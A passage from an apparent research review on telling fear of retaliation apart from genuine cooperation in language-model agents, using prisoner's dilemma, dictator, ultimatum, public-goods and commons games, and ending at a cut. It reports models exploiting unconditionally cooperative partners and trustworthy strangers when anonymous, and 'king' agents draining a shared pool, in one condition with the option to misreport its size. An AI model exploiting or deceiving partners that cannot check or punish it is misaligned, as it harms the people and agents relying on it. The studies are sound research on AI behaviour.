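Other details suggest that the models had trouble with the task itself. Cooperation under the record systems tended to rise when δ was lower, although a shorter future gives a good reputation less time to bring benefits. It also tended to rise when the prompt displayed fewer past rounds. Doubts about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the models' written justifications, far more than in the other versions of the games. The drop from 0.59 to 0.32 therefore reflects both a weaker threat of retaliation and a harder problem. To isolate the threat, an experimenter could keep the changing partners and the display of past rounds, and vary only whether the next partner will see what the agent does now.

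## Pairing the agent with a partner that never retaliates

An experimenter can also remove retaliation without ending the game, by pairing the agent with a partner that could retaliate but never does. The partner is usually a short program that cooperates in every round. The prompt doesn't describe the partner's strategy, so the agent has to learn it by playing.

For comparison, the same agent plays against a tit-for-tat partner with the same prompt. The table shows how three scripted partners respond if the agent defects once, in round 3.

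| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always-cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The experimenter records when the agent first defects and how often it defects again after seeing its partner's response. A self-interested agent should keep defecting against the partner that always cooperates, but return to cooperating with tit-for-tat if the continuation probability δ is high enough. The threat effect is the cooperation rate with tit-for-tat minus the rate with the partner that always cooperates.

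### Why a deterred agent may never find out

All three partners look identical until the agent defects. An agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation may therefore never discover that its partner never retaliates, and it will cooperate in every round just as a kind agent would.

Suppose the agent thinks its partner never retaliates with probability q and otherwise plays grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, steady cooperation earns 3/(1−δ). Steady defection earns 5/(1−δ) from a harmless partner and 5 + δ/(1−δ) from grim trigger. Defecting is the better plan if

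q × 5/(1−δ) + (1−q) × [5 + δ/(1−δ)] > 3/(1−δ)

which simplifies to q > 1 − 1/(2δ). At a δ of 0.9, the agent should defect only if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that the partner is harmless. Rounds of mutual cooperation don't change q, because both kinds of partner would have played them the same way.

If the agent expects tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger, it risks much less by experimenting. It can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it sees whether the partner retaliates, and then exploit the partner only if it didn't. At the same δ, this plan raises the agent's expected payoff if q is above about 4%. So whether a self-interested agent tests its partner depends heavily on how forgiving it expects the partner to be.

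Defection against a partner that never retaliates is thus more informative than cooperation with one. For cooperation to be informative, the experimenter must make sure the agent knows that defecting is safe. The prompt could state the partner's rule, or the program could occasionally change the agent's move to a defection and let it see that the partner doesn't retaliate.

### What the conditional rates measure

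Researchers often summarize play by how likely an agent is to cooperate after each kind of round. Three of these rates matter here:

- Cooperation after the partner cooperated shows whether the agent repays cooperation. An agent that fears losing a valuable partner would also score high.
- Cooperation after the partner defected shows whether the agent forgives or punishes.
- Cooperation after a successful defection, meaning a round in which the agent defected and the partner cooperated, shows whether the agent goes back to cooperating when it could try to exploit the partner again.

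Only the last of these bears directly on fear of retaliation, and its timing matters. In the table above, the agent's defection in round 3 succeeds against all three partners. When it chooses its move for round 4, it hasn't yet seen any response, so if it returns to cooperation, it may be trying to limit the damage. By round 5, it knows whether the partner retaliated. If it still cooperates with a partner that didn't, it is probably not acting out of fear.

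Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated the rate after successful defections. They found that the older Claude 3 Haiku often went back to cooperating, while Gemini models tended to exploit cooperative partners. Affonso calculated only the first two rates, pooling results from ten cooperation games and all opponents, and used them to sort 25 models into groups. The table shows some of these models.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Affonso's group |
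|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost always punished defection, so its partners can expect retaliation if they cheat it. This doesn't show whether Opus would cheat a partner that couldn't punish it, because an agent can be quick to retaliate without being deterred by retaliation itself.

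The two rates are also not enough to justify the label "grudge-holder". Affonso gives it to models that cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 3% after defection, and compares them to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after its partner defects. Grim trigger differs because it keeps defecting after the partner has returned to cooperation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this behaviour in the older GPT-4, which switched permanently to defection after a single defection by its partner. The grouping is also slightly inconsistent, since Affonso lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator although its rates of 72.2% and 1.5% meet the definition of a grudge-holder.

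Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defection than after cooperation, a pattern that Affonso says matches no known strategy. Pooling the results of all ten games may have contributed to this. In one of them, the El Farol bar problem, going to the bar is worthwhile only if enough others stay home, so it can make sense to do the opposite of the other players. But every model's rates include that game, and only Llama's were reversed.

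### Agents whose defections went unanswered

The most direct test comes from Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model from 2025, play 50 games against each of five scripted partners. In the prompt, they asked which action best served the model's long-run interest, gave a 70% chance of another round, and included up to ten past rounds, but every game lasted thirty rounds. The table shows the model's average probability of defecting after it finished reasoning.

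| Partner | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60% | 98% |
| Tit-for-tat | 55% | 73% |
| Grim trigger | 63% | 93% |
| Random | 75% | 93% |

In the last ten rounds, the model cooperated about 27% of the time with tit-for-tat and 2% with the partner that always cooperated, a threat effect of 25 percentage points. In the first ten rounds, the effect was only 5 points. The model defected more than half the time before it could have learned much about its partner, so most of its early defection was not a response to finding the partner harmless.

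Tirapongprasert and colleagues traced how the later defection came about by cutting off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asking what kind of partner it faced and what it would do. The model generally settled on a view of its partner before it settled on a move. In one game, it concluded in round 14 that the partner had cooperated no matter what the model did, and it decided to defect within about five more sentences. Across the games, its average confidence that this partner always cooperated rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to 100% in the last ten.

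The threat effect would probably have been larger if the model had recognized tit-for-tat more reliably. As mutual defections filled the ten-round history, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a partner that always defects. In rounds where it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate. The threat was also weak, because a δ of 0.7 is only just above the threshold of 2/3 for tit-for-tat, and a single defection loses the agent only a tenth of a point overall. An agent that defects throughout loses much more, earning an expected 7.3 points instead of 10.

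Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of worry about punishment inside the model. They divided each round's reasoning into forty segments and used a method that estimates which words a layer of the network is inclined to produce. These estimates included words such as "punish" and "retaliate" in 59% of segments against the always-cooperating partner and 70% against tit-for-tat. The rate was highest (74%) against the random partner, which doesn't respond to the model's moves. The rate therefore seems to depend on how unpredictable a partner is rather than how likely it is to retaliate.

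Other models have done the opposite with a partner that never retaliates. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) paired the older open model Mixtral with partners that defected at random at a fixed rate, whatever Mixtral did. Mixtral usually defected in the first few rounds, then tended to switch to cooperation if the partner kept cooperating. Its earlier defections had not been punished, so it probably didn't switch out of fear of retaliation. Reciprocity is a better explanation. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 3 against opponents with different rates of defection. According to the survey, Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated. A self-interested agent that knew the opponent's rule would have exploited the constant cooperator most of all.

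For newer models, the best evidence comes from Affonso's matches against a partner that always cooperates. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6) cooperated with this partner 100% of the time, and far less with a partner that always defected. An agent that cooperated only to avoid retaliation might have done the same for most of the match, because it couldn't learn that defecting was safe without trying it. The tenth round is better evidence, because it was announced as the last and no partner could retaliate after it. If the 100% is exact, Anthropic's models cooperated in that round too. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all its cooperation matches, including those against the partner that always cooperated.

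This is evidence that the Anthropic models cooperate out of reciprocity rather than fear of retaliation, but the sample is only one match per model. The evidence is least certain for Sonnet 4.5, because it cooperated in only 32% of last rounds across all games and partners. The low cooperation with defectors is some evidence against unconditional cooperation, but an agent that cared about its partner might still punish it in the middle of a match to bring it back to cooperation, which would benefit both.

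### Cooperative partners that do retaliate

A cooperative partner may still retaliate. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 known strategies. Matches lasted either 50 rounds or until a random ending, which had a 5% chance of occurring each round, and each pairing played 20 times. The models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and shifted towards defection against hostile ones.

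Many cooperative strategies, including tit-for-tat, retaliate when provoked, so an agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation would come to cooperate with them too. Singh and colleagues don't report a separate cooperation rate for the partner that always cooperates, and they don't name the models they tested. They also contradict themselves on whether the models adapted faster than people when an opponent changed strategy. Their payoff figures are also puzzling. They report that the AI player cooperated 81.4% of the time against fixed strategies and earned an average of 4.25, but with their payoffs, a player that cooperates that often can earn at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 ≈ 3.4 points per round. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about either motive.

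*SODE* compares partners it calls generous and extortionate, but all of them punish defection. Each cooperates with a probability that depends on both players' previous moves. The table shows how each partner responds to a successful defection by the agent, and the agent's long-run average points per round, calculated from the published probabilities.

| Partner | Cooperates after the agent's successful defection | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
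|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Mild extortion | 0% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mild generosity | 8% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Strong generosity | 18% | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even the most generous partner responds to a successful defection by defecting 82% of the time. Steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against all four partners. An agent that worked out the partners' rules would therefore have a selfish reason to cooperate even with extortionists. An agent that saw only the extortionists' frequent defections might reasonably stop cooperating with them.

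*SODE* tested five small open models in 30-round matches, with 50 matches per partner. The table's first metric is the reciprocity score introduced earlier. The second is the cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus the rate after the agent cooperated and the partner defected.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | After mutual cooperation minus after being cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
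| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled 7B version) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3-8B almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation and almost never after being cheated. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more after being cheated. Neither metric covers what a model does after it cheats a cooperating partner, so these results don't show whether the models would cheat a harmless one.

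Another difficulty is that an agent may defect against a harmless partner without considering retaliation. In some rounds, Qwen3-8B assumed that its partner would cooperate with a fixed probability, calculated the expected points for a single round and chose to defect. An agent that reasons this way will also defect against a partner that retaliates, because it ignores how its move affects the partner's next one. When the researchers added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score, Qwen3-8B's first metric rose from 0.53 to 0.80, and it kept cooperating with generous partners. The same reminder made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B.

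*SODE* also includes single-round games against strangers, who have no later move in which to retaliate. The prompt usually showed the stranger's reputation, which reflected their past behaviour, and told the model either that future opponents would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous. The three reasoning models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo) cooperated about 12 percentage points more when their choice was public, but 53 points more with strangers of high reputation than with those of low reputation. However, when their choice was anonymous, they sometimes defected more against strangers with the highest possible reputation score than against those one point below it. *SODE* interprets this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when doing so won't harm the model's own reputation.

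## Adding and removing the partner's power to reject or punish

An agent can't tell that a scripted partner never retaliates until it tests the partner. One-shot games with stated rules avoid this problem, because the agent knows before it moves whether the other player can respond. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) suggests a division and the second (the responder) accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

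The dictator game differs from the ultimatum game only in that the partner can't reject the offer, so a dictator gives without any threat. The average ultimatum offer minus the average dictator gift therefore estimates the threat effect, measured by the share offered instead of the cooperation rate.

Robert Forsythe and colleagues established this comparison in 1994 by having people play both games for money. People gave less as dictators, and the researchers concluded that a taste for fairness alone could not explain ultimatum offers. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a later review of dictator experiments by Christoph Engel, in which people gave about 28% on average. For the ultimatum game, Affonso cites a review of 37 studies in which people offered 40% on average. The difference of 12 percentage points suggests that people would still give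 about 70% of their typical offer if it could not be rejected. This is a rough estimate, since the two reviews cover different experiments.

### Why a fair offer can be selfish

Suppose a proposer with $100 cares only about its own money. It thinks that the smallest offer the responder will accept is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. An offer of x dollars, up to 50, then has an x/50 chance of acceptance and an expected payoff of

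(100 − x) × x/50

Offering $20 earns $32 on average, offering $40 earns $48, and offering $50 earns the maximum, $50. This selfish proposer therefore splits the money equally, although it would give nothing as a dictator. If it instead expected the responder to accept any positive amount, it would offer $1, and the threat effect would be only one point, even though avoiding rejection was its only reason for offering anything.

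A proposer's beliefs about the responder therefore matter, and language models are lenient responders. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that, on average, GPT-4o would accept as little as 10% of the money, the reasoning model o1 as little as 7%, and DeepSeek-R1 as little as 22%. A selfish proposer that knew it was facing one of these models would offer much less than half. The experimenter can remove uncertainty about the responder by stating in the prompt which offers it will accept.

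### What models give when nobody can reject

Einwiller and colleagues had eight models play the dictator game, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each version ten times per setting. Most models usually split the money equally. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away more than half, while Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined than the others to favour itself.

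The gifts also depended on details unrelated to the recipient's power. Gemini was far more generous when the prompt gave the amount in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Several models became more generous when the researchers replaced a short system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with the long one written for DeepSeek's own assistant. A difference between one dictator prompt and one ultimatum prompt may therefore reflect their wording. An experimenter should write several versions of each and check that the difference holds across them.

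Since the money is hypothetical, an equal split may also be a model's standard answer to a question about dividing things. One possible explanation Einwiller and colleagues offer is that models rely on fairness as a safe answer.

Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning, running each game 100 times per model. The table includes their one-shot prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

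| Models (without / with reasoning) | Dictator gift, without reasoning | Dictator gift, with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma cooperation, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma cooperation, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% | 100% | 96% |

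Reasoning reduced the gift in every pair. The reasoning models still gave about as much as people do, or more, to a recipient who could do nothing in return, so the risk of rejection cannot explain those gifts.

Concern for the recipient may not explain these gifts either. In the earlier model of care, the agent values each of its partner's points at v. A dictator loses 1 and gains v for each dollar it gives away, so it should give nothing if v is below 1 and everything if v is above 1. An equal split requires some other motive, such as a preference for equality. DeepSeek-V3 split the money almost equally but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, which looks more like a habit of dividing things in half than a general concern for its partner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking kept two-thirds of the money but cooperated in 96 of 100 dilemmas. A model's dictator gift is therefore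 a poor guide to how it treats partners in other games, even games where the partner also can't respond.

### Altruism inside a small model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the dictator and ultimatum games with closely matched prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. As a dictator with $100, the model gave 46.4% on average. That is only 3.6 points below an equal split, so the threat of rejection could raise its offers very little unless it led the model to offer more than half. People give 28% as dictators, so they have much more room to raise their offers. The paper plots the model's ultimatum offers but doesn't state their average, so it gives no exact figure for the threat's effect.

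The model gave without needing a threat, but adding one word to the prompt greatly changed how much it gave. Its gift fell to 22.1% when the prompt described it as a "selfish" decision maker and rose to 49.1% when the word was "generous".

They then looked for the source of this difference inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, which often have a recognizable meaning. They picked out the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. Some of these features were more active on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, and others on tasks that call for a quick association.

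To test whether the features affected giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the features associated with multi-step reasoning reduced the gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Replacing the quick-association features reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features reduced it by 0.6 points.

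Next, the researchers combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it under the neutral prompt. Pushing the model's activity in the generous direction raised its dictator gifts and its ultimatum offers, and pushing it in the selfish direction lowered both. If the model had based its ultimatum offers only on the risk of rejection, weakening the features behind dictator giving should have had little effect on them. At least part of the offer therefore seems to come from the same internal source as giving when the partner can't reject.

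That source may be closer to equality than to kindness. The generous adjustment also raised the minimum offer the model would accept as a responder. A stronger preference for equal shares would explain that increase, while greater kindness toward the partner would not obviously do so. Some of the features also promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

### Offers from newer models

Three of Affonso's games are about fairness: the ultimatum game, the dictator game and third-party punishment, in which an observer can pay to reduce a dictator's payoff. The players divide 100 tokens. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, offered 40 to 50% of the tokens, and OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less.

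We can't separate fairness from fear of rejection using these offers alone, and Affonso doesn't report dictator gifts for each model. But the prompts have the same structure in all the games, so anyone could use the published choices to calculate a threat effect for each of the 25 models. That effect would not be strictly one-shot, because Affonso ran most games for ten rounds. Over repeated rounds, a responder has an extra reason to reject a low offer early, since doing so may bring better offers later.

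### Rejection without harm, and punishment by an outsider

The ultimatum game adds a responder who can both judge the offer and punish the proposer by rejecting it. A proposer may want to avoid disapproval even when it doesn't lower their payoff. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, used a variant in which the responder can judge but not punish. If the responder rejects the offer, the responder gets nothing but the proposer keeps its share. Bolton and Zwick studied this variant with people in 1995 and called it the impunity game.

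Chan and colleagues chose this game, in which the proposer keeps its money after a rejection, because they had trouble writing realistic stories in which the proposer would lose it too. They tested older models only as responders, but the game would also be a useful control for proposers. The table compares it with the other games.

| Game | Who can respond | What the proposer or dictator can lose | What a purely selfish player offers |
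|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Impunity | The recipient, by refusing its own share | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ultimatum | The recipient, by rejecting the whole division | Its entire share | Enough to make acceptance likely |
| Dictator with an observer | An outsider, by paying for a penalty | The penalty | Enough to avoid the penalty |

If an agent offers 45% in the ultimatum game and 30% in the impunity game, the 15-point difference comes from the prospect of losing its own share. If it gives 20% in the dictator game, the 10-point difference from the impunity game comes from the recipient's ability to refuse. The agent might want the recipient's approval, or it might be concerned that an insulted recipient will refuse and end up with nothing.

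Adding an observer who can punish the dictator creates a threat in the dictator game without giving the recipient any power. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews experiments in which people behaved more generously when a third party could punish them. In a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, some people in every society punished unfair divisions, and they did so less often as the divisions became more equal.

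Li and Shirado tested models as punishers, so their results show how credible a model's threat to punish would be. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials when it had seen someone treat another player badly, but in only 13 when it was the victim. For o1, the figures were 59 and 4. GPT-4o would therefore probably punish an agent for cheating someone else in front of it, but not for cheating GPT-4o itself. An experiment on whether the threat of punishment changes a model's behavior would instead put the model in the dictator's role and compare its gifts with and without an observer who could punish.

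### Groups that can punish free-riders

Withholding future contributions in a public goods game hurts everyone, including other contributors, so many experiments let players pay to punish particular group members. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran such a game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Groups of four play ten rounds, and each player receives 20 tokens per round. Every token in the shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6. In the version with punishment, players then see one another's contributions and can assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

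A player who contributes all 20 tokens instead of none gives up 12, so it breaks even if contributing spares it four punishment points. Its three groupmates can assign up to 30 between them. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, whereas the models' contributions fell slightly.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Final-round contribution, no punishment | Final-round contribution, with punishment | Change | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
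|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | +0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | +0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | +0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The last column may help explain this. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more received clearly more punishment, so the threat gave them a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. If the column counts punishment points, contributing an extra token in a group of 32B models saved a player 0.75 tokens in punishment and cost 0.6, a net gain of only 0.15 tokens. Teo warns that these targeting results are unstable, and that the software recorded a zero whenever it could not read a model's punishment decision.

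A simpler explanation may be that the models didn't know about the threat of punishment when they decided how much to contribute. Teo states that the paper's appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, and the prompts asking for a contribution describe the pot, the payoffs and the number of rounds but don't mention punishment. A separate prompt introduces it after the players have contributed. When deciding how much to contribute, a model could at best have inferred the threat from lower earnings in earlier rounds. The experiment therefore can't show how these models respond to a threat they know about. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a game with the same payoffs but explains the punishment stage before asking for a contribution.

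Agents may also be able to choose whether others can punish them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that gave people this choice. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and one whose members cannot. They then decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment costs 1 and takes 3 from the recipient. The researchers did not tell the models what goal to pursue, and they counted a player as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

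| Player | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier experiment) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Not available | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
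| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. The two o1 models free-rode in more than half of their decisions and usually avoided the group with sanctions. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined that group and never free-rode. At medium and high effort, o3-mini also used more punishments relative to rewards than any model without explicit reasoning.

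The models chose their own group, so the difference in contributions between the two groups would not isolate the effect of the threat of punishment. A model that already intends to contribute risks less by joining the group with sanctions. That group also lets agents reward each other, so an agent may contribute there to earn rewards. A low punishment count would not show that the threat had no effect, because a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. To measure the effect, the experimenter would have to assign agents to groups and allow punishment but not rewards.

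GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time and always contributed more than 5 tokens in both groups, so its willingness to contribute didn't depend on the threat of a fine. Its groupmates could still have responded to low contributions by contributing less in later rounds.

Another option is to switch punishment off partway through a game, which keeps the players and their history the same. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, disabled punishment in round 15 for simple rule-based agents that drew on a shared resource, and cooperation faded. These agents copy the strategies of higher-earning neighbours, so cooperation declined as profitable overuse spread through the population. A language model could respond at once if the prompt announced the change, and its first move afterwards would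 be the most informative.

### Unconditional cooperation or an unnoticed threat

An agent that behaves the same with and without a threat may be unconditionally cooperative, or it may have failed to account for the threat. Only an agent that gives a substantial share in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game could be unconditionally cooperative.

Other evidence can rule that out. Teo's 32B model contributed about 8 tokens in the final round without punishment, which could suggest moderate unconditional cooperation, but it reciprocated when Teo told it what the other players would contribute, giving roughly half a token more for each extra token in their average contribution. The model also responded to some stated conditions, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round than when the prompt specified ten rounds. Yet it usually kept contributing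 after reading that the current round was the last. It seems to recognize the general type of game but miss what follows from a particular rule, which makes it a poor subject for a test that depends on noticing one.

Making a model reason before it answers is another, imperfect check. In Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps first. Much of its cooperation apparently depended on not examining the payoffs closely. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example they included ensuring its own self-interest, so the procedure may have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

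Reasoning has had much less effect where partners can retaliate. In Affonso's cooperation games, most of which were repeated, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. We would expect this if reasoning mainly removes cooperation that nothing enforces. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and shared only the DeepSeek pair.

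The most direct way to check whether a model understood the threat is to ask it about the rules after it has made its choice. In the ultimatum game, the experimenter can ask what each player would receive after a rejection and how likely the responder is to reject an offer of 10%. The experimenter can also vary how much of its share the proposer loses when the responder rejects. If a model answers these questions correctly, expects low offers to fail and still makes the same offer however much it stands to lose, it probably understood the threat and would share without it.

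## Giving one agent more power over a shared resource

An experimenter can also give the agent more power instead of taking power away from its partner. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) does this with SovSim, a simulation in which four copies of a language model draw on a pool of money that regrows if they leave enough of it. SovSim extends GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in which agents with equal rights manage fishing, grazing or pollution. According to Borah, only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, and the rest failed mostly because they didn't foresee the long-term effects of what they took.

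In SovSim the pool starts at $120 and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. Agents take money in multiples of $3, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses and the game is over. An agent's payoff for the round, in points, is

(amount it took)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4

Each dollar an agent takes earns it a third of a point but lowers all four agents' scores by a quarter of a point each. The agent therefore gains a net 1/12 of a point, and the other three lose 3/4 of a point in total. The four agents can take $60 in total from a full pool, or $15 each, without shrinking the next round's pool.

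Borah compared four conditions. Ordinary agents can take at most $30 per round in all of them.

| Condition | Order of moves | Most the powerful agent can take |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | Four citizens choose at the same time | No powerful agent |
| Boss | Three workers choose, then the boss sees what they took and chooses | $30 |
| King | Three peasants choose, then the king sees what they took and chooses | Everything left |
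| King who can misreport | The king announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not, then play continues as above | Everything left |

### What a selfish king should do

Suppose each peasant takes $15 from a full pool, which leaves $75 for the king.

| King takes | King's points this round | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 18.75 | $120 |
| $15 | 20 | $120 |
| $45 | 22.5 | $60 |
| $75 | 25 | None |

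Taking everything earns the king the most in that round but ends the game. A king that takes everything in round 1 finishes with 25 points. If the peasants keep taking $15 each, a king that takes $15 for eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth finishes with 11 × 20 + 25 = 245 points. A self-interested king would therefore seize the pool only in the last round.

This holds even if the king expects the peasants to turn greedy at the end. In round 11, taking everything earns 25 points. Taking $15 earns 20 points and lets the pool refill to $120. If the peasants then take $30 each in round 12, the king can still take the last $30 for another 10 points, for a total of 30. Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reasoning backward from a known last round doesn't remove the reason to cooperate, because the pool's regrowth rewards restraint whether or not anyone retaliates.

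### How long the pools lasted

Borah ran eleven models five times each in every condition. All are older than the models Perrault and Wilder tested in October 2026. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds, and how long the pool lasted on average under a king who could not misreport.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport | Average rounds under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
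| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
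| All 55 runs | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 | |

Averaged over the eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport. Borah's main results table covers only the first six models, for which the survival rate fell by 53.3%, 76.7% and 86.7% respectively. For the other five models, it fell by only 12% with a boss, but with a king it fell about as much as it did for the first six.

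Models varied widely around these averages. Adding a boss did not reduce survival in six of the eleven models. Under a king, two models never lost the pool and seven always did. The five runs of each model are not independent tests, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash produced identical scores in all five runs with a king, so those runs count as only one test. When Borah added randomness, GPT-4o under a king fell from five surviving runs to four, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed every time.

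Whether the pool survives doesn't fully measure how much the agents cooperated. The group earns the most if nobody takes anything, since each agent then gets 30 points per round. Among equals, GPT-4o's and Llama's groups both kept the pool alive in every run, but GPT-4o's earned 1,052 points on average and Llama's 920. GPT-4o took less than the pool could replace, which lowers its score on Borah's efficiency measure because that measure treats $60 a round as ideal.

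### Collapses that cost the king too

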